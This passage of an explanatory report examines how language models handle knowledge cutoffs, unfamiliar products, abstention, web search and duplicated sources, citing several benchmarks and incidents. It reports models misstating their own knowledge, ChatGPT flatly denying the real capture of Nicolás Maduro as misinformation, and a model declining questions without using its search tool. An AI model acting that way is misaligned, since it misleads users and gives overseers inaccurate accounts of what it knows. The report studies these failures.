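An effective cutoff may be later than the stated one because, as Paleka and colleagues point out, developers define the date differently and some may count only pretraining. The examples of preferred answers that developers gather afterwards can then add a little newer information. GPT-3.5 Turbo's second drop, seven months after its stated cutoff, and GPT-5.6 Sol's result are both consistent with this. Some of the apparent knowledge could also be good guessing, since a well-informed reader can often rule out one or two of four options.

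The effective cutoff also depends on the topic. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached its low level in March 2026 on the course of markets, in June on industries and supply chains, and in August on economics and policy. The difference is much larger for Llama 3.3 70B, whose effective cutoff is September 2023 on the news questions but mid-2021 on a test of financial figures described below. Likewise, a model could know that a recent phone exists but not reliably know its battery capacity. *HindsightBench* (2026) therefore measures the effective cutoff on the same task that the model will perform, rather than using a date from another test.

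### Knowing a fact and claiming to know it

A training cutoff describes a whole period, so a model asked about one product still has to judge whether it knows that particular fact. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* with a benchmark called FinDendro. They were concerned with financial forecasting, where an analyst who tests a model on past share prices needs to know whether it is predicting the prices or remembering them. One way to find out is to ask the model what it already knows.

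FinDendro has 2,226 dated US facts from January 1999 to September 2026. They comprise 1,353 monthly economic figures, 540 month-end share prices and 333 outcomes of the Federal Reserve's policy on interest rates. Each fact leads to four prompts:

- The plain question asks for the value and lists the candidates. For US inflation in June 2023 these were 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%.
- The recall question lists each candidate twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and a best guess. The inflation question then has eight options, and the model's choice gives both an answer and a claim about whether it knows the answer.
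- The prediction question also pairs the candidates with claims, but asks the model to predict the value.
- The dated prediction adds an instruction to answer as if today were the last day of the previous month.

A model can get many of these questions right without remembering anything. Economic figures often barely move, so the option closest to last month's value is frequently correct. Qian and colleagues excluded the 47% of numerical facts for which that strategy works. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of the months, so the researchers averaged the separate accuracy scores for rises, cuts and unchanged rates. A model that always answers "unchanged" then scores one third. These controls leave 1,340 facts, on which guessing would score about 27%.

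| Model | Correct on controlled facts | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it says it doesn't | Knowledge ends | Claims end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 |

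GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly but claimed to know only about 45% of them, a gap of some 30 percentage points. The 45% is an estimate based on the paper's other figures. The paper reports 38%, but that covers all 2,226 facts, so comparing it with the 76% exaggerates the gap somewhat.

All four models were more accurate on the facts they claimed to know than on the others. This held when Qian and colleagues compared facts from the same period, so the gap isn't merely due to higher accuracy on earlier years. Within periods, the gap was largest for GPT-4o, at 39 percentage points, and smallest for DeepSeek-V3.2, at 8.

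When GPT-5 said it did not know a fact from before its effective cutoff, its guess was still right about 75% of the time. For example, it said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then chose the correct answer, $55.51. Qian and colleagues conclude that such disclaimers can't show that a model is really forecasting.

A model that says "I do not know" but picks the right option may be describing its knowledge fairly. The options are about one typical monthly change apart, so a model with a rough memory of Intel's share price could pick the right one without knowing the price to the cent. The results by type of fact fit this interpretation. GPT-5 was right about 59% of share prices but claimed to know only 5%. For all four models, the gap between accuracy and claimed knowledge was much smaller on the Federal Reserve's decisions, which involve no decimals.

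For newer products, the most relevant results are those on facts from after each model's effective cutoff. GPT-5 denied knowing practically all of these facts, compared with 97% for GPT-4o, 96% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and only 78% for Llama-3.3-70B. Llama's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it kept claiming knowledge until early 2023, seven quarters longer. Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, claimed to know about 70% of all the facts but got only 36% to 37% of the controlled ones right.

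These end dates depend on a threshold. Qian and colleagues take a model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020 (B) and the chance level (C), and set the threshold halfway between them:

T = C + ½(B − C)

The researchers date the end of a model's knowledge to the last quarter in which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above a threshold. For a model with 75% accuracy in the earlier years, the threshold would be 51%. They date the end of its claims to knowledge to the last quarter in which it claims to know facts at more than half its earlier rate. When they replaced one half with one third, the gap between the two dates stayed at six to seven quarters for Llama-3.3-70B but grew from one quarter to six for GPT-4o, so only Llama's gap is well established.

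The dated prompts had an effect similar to that of the altered system prompt in Paleka and colleagues' example. When GPT-5 answered as of a past date, its claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B also stopped making most of their claims without becoming less accurate. DeepSeek-V3.2 made more claims, again with almost no change in accuracy. An instruction about dates can evidently change how often a model claims prior knowledge with little effect on its accuracy.

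FinDendro provides less evidence on open-ended questions, where a model has no list to choose from. Its questions also name the month and year, the kind of cue that seemed to prompt Qwen3-1.7B's refusals in Kazei's test. The high rates of "I do not know" after the cutoff may therefore not carry over to product names. The models it tested are also old by now. The newest from OpenAI, GPT-5, dates from August 2025.

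### Later events and invented names

A test with open-ended answers gave much worse results for most models. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, built a set of 3,000 questions, EHQ-3000, and analysed the answers of 14 models. The set has 750 questions of each of four types:

- Fabricated entities: people, organisations, places, scientific concepts and works that don't exist.
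- Post-cutoff events: real events in politics, science, sport and other fields from after the models' cutoffs.
- Obscure facts: true but little-known details that a model may or may not have learned.
- Withheld details: questions about a document from which the researchers removed the answer.

A program labelled each reply as an abstention, a hedged answer, an unqualified right answer or an unqualified wrong answer. With N as the number of scored replies, Şenol and colleagues calculate:

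restraint = (abstentions + hedged answers) / N

avoidance of false assertions = 1 − (unqualified wrong answers) / N

A separate prompt asked each model how confident it was. The researchers sorted the unqualified answers into ten bands of confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of right answers. Calibration is 1 minus the average difference, weighted by the number of answers in each band. The composite score, called the Epistemic Honesty Quotient, combines the three:

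composite = 0.30 × restraint + 0.45 × avoidance + 0.25 × calibration

GPT-5.4-mini, for instance, scored 0.28 for restraint, 0.37 for avoidance and 0.63 for calibration, so its composite is 0.41. It gave an unqualified wrong answer to 63% of the questions. The next table shows eight of the 14 models, including those with the highest and lowest scores.

| Model | Abstained or hedged | Right, unqualified | Wrong, unqualified | Calibration | Composite |
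|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 10% | 16% | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 3% | 11% | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86% | 3% | 11% | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57% | 10% | 32% | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 13% | 50% | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 9% | 63% | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 9% | 54% | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 7% | 65% | 0.30 | 0.31 |

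The researchers chose the weights, and the composite mostly rewards declining to answer. Restraint and avoidance differ only by the share of correct answers given without qualification, which was small, so the two scores correlate at 0.99 across the models. Calibration adds different information. GPT-5.4-mini answered most questions outright but had the second-best calibration of the 14 models, so its stated confidence would be somewhat useful for deciding which answers to check.

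A model's reported confidence is meaningful only when the model has given an answer. The prompt told models to report zero if they gave no answer, and they did so in 7% to 80% of abstentions, depending on the model. Some Claude models often reported values around 0.95 after declining, perhaps meaning that they were confident in their decision to decline. Şenol and colleagues therefore left abstentions and hedged answers out of the calibration score.

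The models gave unqualified right answers to 4.8% of the questions about post-cutoff events and 23.6% of those about obscure facts. Across the 14 models, scores on fabricated entities and post-cutoff events had a correlation of 0.95. So a model that avoids making up a career for a non-existent scientist usually also avoids making up the result of an election held after its cutoff. This fits Ferrando and colleagues' finding that new song titles and altered ones activate the same internal feature.

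It is still unclear whether any individual model treats the two types differently. A high correlation means that models rank in roughly the same order on both types, but every model could still abstain more often on one type than on the other. The correlation between ranks is lower, at 0.84, and with only 14 models it could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.44 to 0.99, so some models may well do relatively better on one type.

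The labels also don't separate false rejections, such as "this never happened", from replies such as "I have no information about this, and it may be recent". This difference matters most for products, but a model that regularly denied real events could get the same score as one that gave the second kind of reply.

The models' restraint may also be mere habit, which Şenol and colleagues could not rule out because they asked no matching questions about real, well-known entities or events from before the cutoff. They did run such a check for the withheld details, by putting the missing answer back into the document. In 95.8% of the pairs, models showed restraint when the answer was missing and gave it correctly when it was present. Restraint about withheld details seems largely separate from restraint about fabricated names. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth on fabricated entities and first on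 withheld details, while Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first and eleventh. A model that won't invent a product might therefore still invent a specification missing from the page it has just read.

The scores are less exact because a program labelled the replies. Two people labelled a sample of 560 replies and agreed closely with each other, but the program's labels matched theirs much less closely. The program understated restraint by about 14 percentage points on average, and by less for Claude than for the other models. The four Claude models still took the top four places under the human labels, so their lead looks real, though its size is uncertain.

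The test conditions also differed from normal use. Şenol and colleagues switched off search and excluded any reply for which the model had used reasoning tokens, the text that many newer models write to work through a question before answering. This excluded some of the newest models entirely, because their reasoning can't be turned off. EHQ-3000 therefore can't show whether reasoning would help a model notice that an unfamiliar name could be recent or help it justify a guess.

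The question set also depends on the cutoffs that developers publish. According to the software's PyPI page, *Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ)*, the program skips post-cutoff questions for any model without a documented cutoff. For their own test, Şenol and colleagues used events from after the latest cutoff of any model in the group, so the models were unlikely to have read about them. But these events happened more than two years after Claude 3 Haiku's cutoff and much closer to the cutoffs of newer models, which could explain part of the difference between old and new models. The newer model scored higher in all four pairs of models from the same family, by 0.05 on average, but four pairs are too few to establish a trend.

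### What abstention costs

Neither FinDendro nor EHQ-3000 tests products, and results on events may overstate or understate how well models do with products. Product names rarely contain dates, but a name such as "iPhone 18 Pro" shows where the phone belongs in a series. A model that knows the iPhone 15 could therefore work out that the phone is probably newer than its training text, using a kind of clue that a made-up person's name doesn't provide.

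More abstention is not always better. *FutureBench* (2026) gave models passages containing either the true answer to a question or a planted false one. Without a passage, the models were right about post-cutoff events only 1.3% to 10% of the time. When told to check the passage, Claude 3.7 stopped repeating the planted answer in 247 cases, but it abstained in 243 of these and found the correct answer in only four. With true passages, the same instruction lowered its accuracy from 71.6% to 56% and turned 290 correct answers into abstentions. The model had almost nothing in memory to check either kind of passage against, so the instruction mainly made it more reluctant to answer.

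## Deciding to search and writing the query

A model that can search can look up a newer product instead of guessing or declining to answer. But something has to trigger the search, and the query has to fit the question. In tests from 2025 and 2026, models differed greatly in how often they searched, and they still got many answers wrong after searching.

### What starts a search

A model learns in training to use the search tool for some kinds of question, and the system prompt may add instructions about when to use it. Some products also have a router, a separate system that sorts questions and assigns tools and computing power to each. A user or administrator may also be able to switch search on or off.

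In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how a model's default behavior and its instructions affect whether it searches. They sent the same 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 140 of the prompts, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825.

They then swapped search instructions between OpenAI models, using reverse-engineered copies of the system prompts that may not match the real ones exactly. The older o4-mini searched on 634 prompts under its own instructions and 478 under GPT-5.3-chat's. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 under its own instructions and only 169 under o4-mini's. Instructions clearly affect how often a model searches, but under the same instructions o4-mini still searched more than three times as often as GPT-5.3-chat, most likely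 because of differences in training.

Half of the 1,000 prompts had led ChatGPT to search in the original conversations, so these counts are much higher than they would be in ordinary use. In the conversations users donated to the researchers, ChatGPT searched in about 6% of its replies and Claude in under 3%, though the share has been rising.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A few hours later, shortly before 9 am Eastern Time, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots why the United States had done it: the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the AI search service Perplexity. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes Wired's account of the method.

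ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and blamed the user's confusion on sensational headlines and social media. Perplexity answered that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation. Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's system did not make this mistake, and that accurate reports were already available.

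Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior", since the version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). When it asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. OpenAI probably did not retrain the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. It called the failure a product defect because the companies advertise search as the feature that keeps answers current.

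The two explanations are compatible, since the cutoff explains what ChatGPT answered from memory and a missing search would explain why it relied on memory alone. The second test doesn't prove that ChatGPT never searched on the first morning, because far more had been written about the capture two days later. OpenAI may also have intervened, as Marcus suspected when he got no such error a couple of hours after Wired's test. But Claude and Google's system answered correctly on the first morning, so a lack of published reports can't be the whole explanation.

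Perplexity's spokesperson gave Wired a different reason, saying that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, a flagged question gets less computing power and may be answered from old data. If so, the error began before the model had properly processed the question. AI companies don't disclose how their routing works, so a user who gets an outdated answer can't tell whether the model or the router caused it.

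### Dates in the question

Wired's question mentioned no date, which may have made a search less likely. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial models on 200 multiple-choice questions about common knowledge and 200 about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which was after the models' training cutoffs as far as the researchers knew. Every question had a "not enough information" option, and the models could decide whether to search.

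About 58% of the news questions contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent". The table shows the three models whose searches the test appears to have recorded reliably.

| Model | Searched, all news questions | Searched, with a time cue | Searched, without one | Searched, common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 98% | 82% | 1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90% | 99% | 77% | 1% |
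| Mistral Small | 20% | 34% | 2% | 0% |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast were good at telling the two kinds of question apart, but they missed roughly a fifth of the news questions that had no time cue. Product questions often lack one too. The researchers defined the cues after seeing the results, and the questions with and without them may differ in other ways.

Mistral Small failed differently, by declining to answer 90 of the 152 news questions for which it didn't search. It had a search tool and was right 38 of the 39 times it used it. Its instructions were to search only for current information or obscure facts. Grok 4 Fast had the same instruction and still searched for most of the news questions, so the wording alone doesn't explain Mistral's behaviour.

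Pathirage and Srijomkwan count declining without a search as a failure in their score for the news questions. In its simpler form the score is:

score = (right after a search − wrong or declined without a search) / N

N is the number of questions. GPT-5 mini scored 0.74 and Mistral Small scored −0.38. The penalty for declining is harsh, since admitting ignorance does less harm than inventing an answer. It is still reasonable here, because a model that can look something up should rarely stop at "I don't know".

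Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* found similar inconsistency with products in an informal test of five questions. In September 2026 the site's AI editor asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the newest iPhone. ChatGPT and Gemini named the iPhone 18 Pro, the 18 Pro Max and the iPhone Duo, Apple's first folding phone. Claude named the iPhone 17 series, although it had search enabled. Claude also missed that Google Home worked with other companies' AI, but it correctly named the winner of the 2026 World Cup and the main new Siri feature in iOS 27. When asked for Anthropic's newest flagship model, only ChatGPT gave the right answer, Claude Fable 5.1. Gemini named two older models, and Claude named Claude Opus 5 as the newest publicly available model, though it also mentioned Fable 5.1.

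The article identifies the model as Claude 4.6, a version from February 2026. If that is right, the result of a tournament held that summer can't have been in its training data, so Claude must have searched for it. The World Cup question contained a year and the Siri question contained a version number, while the three questions Claude got wrong had neither. That fits the larger study, but five questions are far too few to establish a pattern.

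### Why confidence is a poor trigger

Searching when unsure and answering from memory when confident works reasonably well for facts that don't change. In *Look It Up*, whose current version reports tests from August 2026, Kale (2025) asked models 783 questions about facts from before their cutoffs and had them give a confidence score for each answer. Without search, GPT-5-mini's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average.

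The rule fails when a fact has changed, because the model can recall the old answer as easily as if it were still true. The chance that a remembered answer is right today is roughly:

P(right today) = P(right at the cutoff) × P(unchanged since)

A model's confidence in an answer mostly reflects how likely the answer was to be right at the training cutoff, rather than whether it has changed since. Suppose a model with a cutoff in early 2026 is 98% confident that the iPhone 17 is the newest series, which was true at the time. By October, Apple has almost certainly released new phones, as it does every autumn, so the answer is almost certainly wrong. The model is still 98% confident, so a rule to search whenever confidence falls below 80% would not make it search.

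A question that asks for the latest product without naming it, such as one about the "newest iPhone", also contains only familiar words. It lacks a name like "iPhone Duo", which might activate the features for unfamiliar names that Ferrando and colleagues found.

The kind of fact and the time since the training cutoff would be a better basis for deciding to search than the model's certainty. A model should search for the newest phone in a series even when it is certain of the answer, but it can safely name the first iPhone from memory. Some evidence suggests that models handle elapsed time badly. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) reports significant misalignment in agents' decisions to use tools as time passes during long conversations.

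A model's confidence becomes even less useful once the model can search. Kale found that, on the same 783 questions, search widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 10 to 27 points for GPT-5-mini and from 14 to 26 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models answered more questions correctly, but they also became overconfident. An overconfident model is likely to accept the result of a poor search when it should search again.

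### Queries written from an outdated memory

A chatbot rarely searches for the user's exact words. Most of the prompts that Amani and colleagues studied had more than 20 terms, while almost all the queries had fewer than 10 to 15, so the models had to select what to keep. Most of the terms in a first query came from the conversation. Only a small share seemed to come from the model's memory, but even one outdated term can spoil a query about a new product.

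The most obvious mistake in a query is an old year. A model whose training text ends in January 2025 may add "2024" or "2025" because those were the latest years it read about. It may also replace an unfamiliar name with an older one, for instance by treating "iPhone Duo" as a typo and searching for the iPhone's dual camera. Or it may search only for the newest version it remembers. There seems to be no published measurement of how often models make these mistakes.

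The developer Puneet_Sai (2025) reported in *Gemini api 2.5 flash does old web search*, an October 2025 thread on Google's developer forum, that Gemini 2.5 gave results from 2024 when asked for a live search. In one reply, Gemini worked out from the date that the 2024 US election must be over, then wrote that it couldn't search for the winner, though the developer had given it the search tool. Google ran the same code and didn't reproduce the problem. Gemini may have given some of these outdated answers because it used an old query, and others because it didn't search at all.

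Suppose that a user asks a model with a cutoff of January 2025, "Which new iPhone takes the best photos?" It is October 2026, and the newest phones the model remembers are the iPhone 16 series. It searches for:

> best iPhone camera 2025 iPhone 16 Pro vs iPhone 16

The search returns accurate reviews from early 2025 that recommend the iPhone 16 Pro. None mentions the iPhone 18 Pro, because the query was for pages written before that phone existed. The model treats the reviews as confirmation and recommends a phone that is two generations old. More searches of this kind would only return more reviews that appear to confirm the same answer.

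A better first query contains nothing that could have gone out of date:

> newest iPhone models Apple

If the results include a recent page from Apple, the model can learn that the iPhone 18 Pro and 18 Pro Max exist. It can then search for "iPhone 18 Pro camera review" and compare the phone with any others it has found. The extra search costs about one cent at the prices Kale gives for OpenAI and Anthropic. If the user had named a phone, the first query should have kept the name exactly as written, even if it looked odd.

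Adding the current year to a query can favour the wrong results. In January 2026, most reviews of the iPhone 17, then four months old, were from 2025, so a search for "best iPhone 2026" could have favoured rumours about the next model. It is safer to leave the year out of the first query and check the dates of the results.

Some queries do need a date. Kale describes a model that was asked who ran the Open Knowledge Foundation, a non-profit, in 2016. It searched for "OKF CEO" and named a later head. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, found the same fault in Chinese legal research, where a case from 2010 may fall under a version of the law that has since changed. Search agents rarely included dates in their queries until the researchers trained one on cases from different periods. In both examples the question contained the right date, so the model did not need to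 supply one from memory.

### How much search helps

The 2023 paper *FreshLLMs*, an early study of search and changing facts, introduced the FreshQA test. Pathirage and Srijomkwan cite the paper as evidence that search helps most with little-known and fast-changing facts. The models from that time are long out of date, and newer tests give a better estimate of how much search helps.

In Kale's test, search raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy on facts from before the cutoff from 52% to 85%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 41% to 75%. Searching corrected 246 of GPT-5-mini's wrong answers but also made 26 of its right answers wrong.

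A second set of 288 questions is closer to the problem of new products, because the answers had changed since the models' cutoffs. The questions were about current facts, such as who leads an organisation now. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions but answered only 61% to 71% correctly. They got every question wrong when they didn't search.

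These figures imply that GPT-5-mini gave about 91 wrong answers, 36 of them without searching. Better decisions about when to search could therefore have prevented at most about 40% of its errors, since it had already searched in the other cases. Kale had annotators examine a sample of failed searches. For Claude Haiku 4.5, they blamed the query in 39% of cases and poor or outdated sources in 48%. In the remaining 13%, the model had found the right information but didn't use it correctly.

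The same models' accuracy rose sharply, to between 85% and 91%, when a simple program searched Google for every question and gave them a summary of the top two results. The models no longer had to decide whether to search, but the program also used a different search engine, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped more.

Search has a less consistent effect on everyday questions. Amani and colleagues took the prompts for which each model had chosen to search, reran them with search disabled, and had GPT-5.6 Luna rate the factual accuracy of both answers on a five-point scale.

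| Model | Prompts searched, of 1,000 | Factual accuracy with search | Same prompts without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

Claude's answers became more complete with search but slightly less accurate. Claude searched for so many prompts that it could probably have answered many of them without searching, which would leave less room for improvement. The ratings are also rough, since in a check of 30 answers, the judge's score for factual accuracy came within one point of the human score only 67% of the time. If the judge worked from memory, it could also have marked true but recent facts as wrong.

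Google's FACTS benchmark tests how well models use search. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same search engine and 1,884 questions that are hard to answer from memory. Many require several steps, such as identifying Yoko Ono's spouse and then finding his birthplace. Gemini 3 Pro did best, answering 83.8% of the questions correctly with an average of 3.4 searches per question. Grok 4 Fast searched most, averaging 4.7 searches, and answered 67.3% correctly. Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer 17% of the questions and was right on 88% of those it attempted.

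These scores don't show how much search adds. The benchmark also tests memory, but with different questions, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure the benefit of search. The paper's only direct comparison covers one of the four groups of search questions, on which Gemini models of the time got 30% right without search and 38% with it. Cheng and colleagues also avoided relying on facts from after the cutoff, because cutoffs differ between models, and kept only questions whose answers should stay the same for five years. A model could therefore do well on FACTS and still treat an outdated iPhone as the newest. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) raises the related problem that a model may already have learned many of the facts that tests of search agents ask it to find.

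Searching on every question would prevent missed searches, but it adds expense and delay and can make some responses worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models more accurate on questions that had answers but worse at declining to answer those that had none, including questions with false premises. Models declined much more often when the results contained direct evidence against the premise, but a search for an invented phone will seldom find such evidence.

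## How much weight search results and subagent reports deserve

A model that has searched for an unfamiliar product has to combine the pages it found with its failure to remember the product. A short calculation shows roughly how much each should count.

### What a failure to remember shows

Suppose a user names a product that the model doesn't recognise. The product may have come out before the model's cutoff, it may have come out since, or it may not exist. Let p(pre), p(post) and p(none) be the probabilities of these cases before taking the model's memory into account, so that they add up to 1.

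Let a be the chance that the model would remember a product released before its cutoff. If the product did come out before the cutoff, the model fails to remember it with probability 1 − a. If it came out later or doesn't exist, the model is certain to fail. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of what the model observed, so p(pre) shrinks to (1 − a) × p(pre) while p(post) and p(none) stay as they were. The odds that the product exists, meaning the probability that it does divided by the probability that it doesn't, are then:

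odds = [(1 − a) × p(pre) + p(post)] / p(none)

If a model doesn't remember a product, that is evidence against a release before the training cutoff, but it doesn't help the model distinguish a later release from a fake. If a later release was two and a half times as likely as a fake before the model consulted its memory, it still is afterwards.

The values p(pre) = 0.3, p(post) = 0.5, p(none) = 0.2 and a = 0.95 might suit a well-known product line a year or so after the cutoff. The odds that the product exists are then (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.5) / 0.2, or 2.575, which is a probability of 72%. The probability was 80% before the model tried to recall the product, so failing to recall it lowers the probability by only eight percentage points.

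A model that assumes today's date is its training cutoff rules out later releases, so it sets p(post) to 0. The other two probabilities rise to 0.6 and 0.4 so that they add up to 1. The odds that the product is real become (0.05 × 0.6) / 0.4, or 0.075, and the probability drops to 7%. The model would call the product a fake, and its reasoning would be correct given the date it assumed.

All these inputs are illustrative. A model can estimate them from the time since its cutoff, the company's release habits and the way the user mentions the product. If someone asks how to pair the headphones they have just unboxed, p(none) is very small. The chance *a* also varies a great deal. For a minor speech model it might be 0.3, which, with the same starting probabilities, gives 78%, or 51% for the model with the wrong date. Even that model shouldn't call an obscure product a fake, since it probably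 wouldn't have remembered a real one.

The formula leaves out forecasts from the model's training data, which can be good evidence that a product exists. ChatGPT had learned that the iPhone 16 was expected in autumn 2024, so by June 2025 it should have been fairly confident that the phone was on sale.

### What the pages add

Finding a page about a product multiplies the odds that the product exists by the chance of finding such a page if it exists, divided by the chance of finding one if it doesn't. If half of real products have such a page but only a tenth of non-existent ones do, the page multiplies the odds by 5. Two independent pages multiply the odds by 25. If both pages copy one press release, the second would have appeared whether or not the release was true, so together they multiply the odds by only 5.

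| The model's belief about the date | No pages | Two copies of one press release | Two independent pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows for the time since its cutoff | 72% | 93% | 98% |
| Assumes that no time has passed | 7% | 27% | 65% |

Getting the date right multiplies the odds by about 34, more than the two independent pages do. A model needs four such pages to pass 95% with the wrong date, but only two with the right one. So the easiest improvement is to establish today's date, from the system prompt or the newest results, before judging anything else.

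### Which pages count for more

The ratio of 5 is only an example, and for some pages it should be far higher. A company almost never publishes documentation on its own site for a product that doesn't exist. If the ratio for this documentation is 100, it raises the 72% to over 99% and the 7% to 88%. Articles about next autumn's phone have a ratio close to 1 as evidence of a release, because writers publish them whether or not the company ends up using the name. The ratio is also close to 1 for pages like Felo AI's invitation to try "Gemini 4.0 Pro", because anyone can guess the next version number. Shop listings and articles by established reviewers fall somewhere in between.

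Models don't always rank sources this way by themselves. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that the company's early research agents consistently chose content farms, sites written to rank highly in search, over more authoritative pages that ranked lower. Human testers noticed this, and adding advice on source quality to the prompts helped. Models do have some preference for official sources, but *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), which compared government sources with social media accounts, found that repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference, according to the summary in Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), *Copies Are Not Confirmations*.

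Repetition is a serious problem because so much published text is copied. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample held only about 28% of the collection, which left out many matching articles, and because the method misses rewrites. When three language models each reworded 200 articles, it linked none of the reworded versions to the originals. Most of the copies they labelled came from news agencies or from papers with the same owner, and few came from press releases, but coverage of a new product probably relies on press releases more than news in general does.

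The same team then tested whether language models treat copies as confirmation. They gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, in reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true.

| Share of false claims accepted | One report | Three copies | Three copies, labelled as one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
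| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models, Llama and phi4, treated copies as confirmation and ignored the label. The Gemini models accepted claims slightly more often with three copies than with one report, but the difference was too small to be reliable. Three copies of one source should count for about as much as one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a single report 64% of the time but accepted none of the labelled copies. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so Gemini 2.5 Pro must have been rejecting the true claims as well. When it could also answer "unsure", it did so every time. Learning that five articles about a phone all go back to one press release is a reason to count them once, but not to conclude that the phone is fake.

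Counting each source once can also be too strict. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built an artificial test in which the right answer is computable. Two sources each send three reports about a yes-or-no fact, and every report is right 65% of the time. The researchers varied the correlation between the errors of reports from the same source. When all three reports from a source agree, their combined weight is:

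| Correlation within the source | Weight, in independent reports |
|---|---|
| 0 (errors are separate) | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 |
| 1 (pure copies) | 1.00 |

Shao and colleagues told the models these parameters and then instructed them to count each source once. When errors were separate, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly in all 744 cases, and their answers got worse. The published figures imply that both were almost exactly right without the instruction and about 21 percentage points off in a typical case with it. Claude Haiku 5.5 also lost accuracy when errors were separate, but gained when the reports were pure copies. Search results don't include how strongly two pages' errors are correlated, so the newer models' accurate answers here don't show that they would judge real pages as well.

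A reworded press release adds no evidence to the maker's announcement, but a review by someone who has held the phone adds some, even if the reviewer also read the announcement. In the earlier example, the announcement and the review together would count for more than one page but less than two, so the probability would be between 93% and 98%.

A grading prompt in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a workable test of independence. The grader traces each page's support for a claim to its original source, called the evidence root, and groups the pages by root. Several pages from one organisation share a root, and a page that only reports what "multiple outlets" have written has none of its own. When pages don't name their sources, new details hint at independence. Metales and colleagues found that the share of an article's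 names that were missing from an earlier one separated AI rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly. But this measure recognised only 17% of the articles that people had derived from a common source, so an extra detail is far from proof of independence.

### Dates and missing results

How much weight a page deserves depends partly on when it was written. An article from before a product's release can only report plans or guesses, even if it states a price as fact. An article from after the release can still be out of date about which product is newest. For example, someone who wrote on 1 August 2026 that Gemini 3.6 Flash was Google's newest Flash model was probably right, but only for another twelve days. Pages about phones usually stay current longer because major releases come about once a year. Some publishers also update a page's date without changing the text, so the products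 it compares are often a better guide to its age than the date.

A search that finds nothing is evidence against a product's existence, just as a model's failure to remember the product is. If the search had probability s of finding the product if it existed, then finding nothing multiplies the odds that it exists by 1 − s, assuming that a search for a non-existent product would also find nothing.

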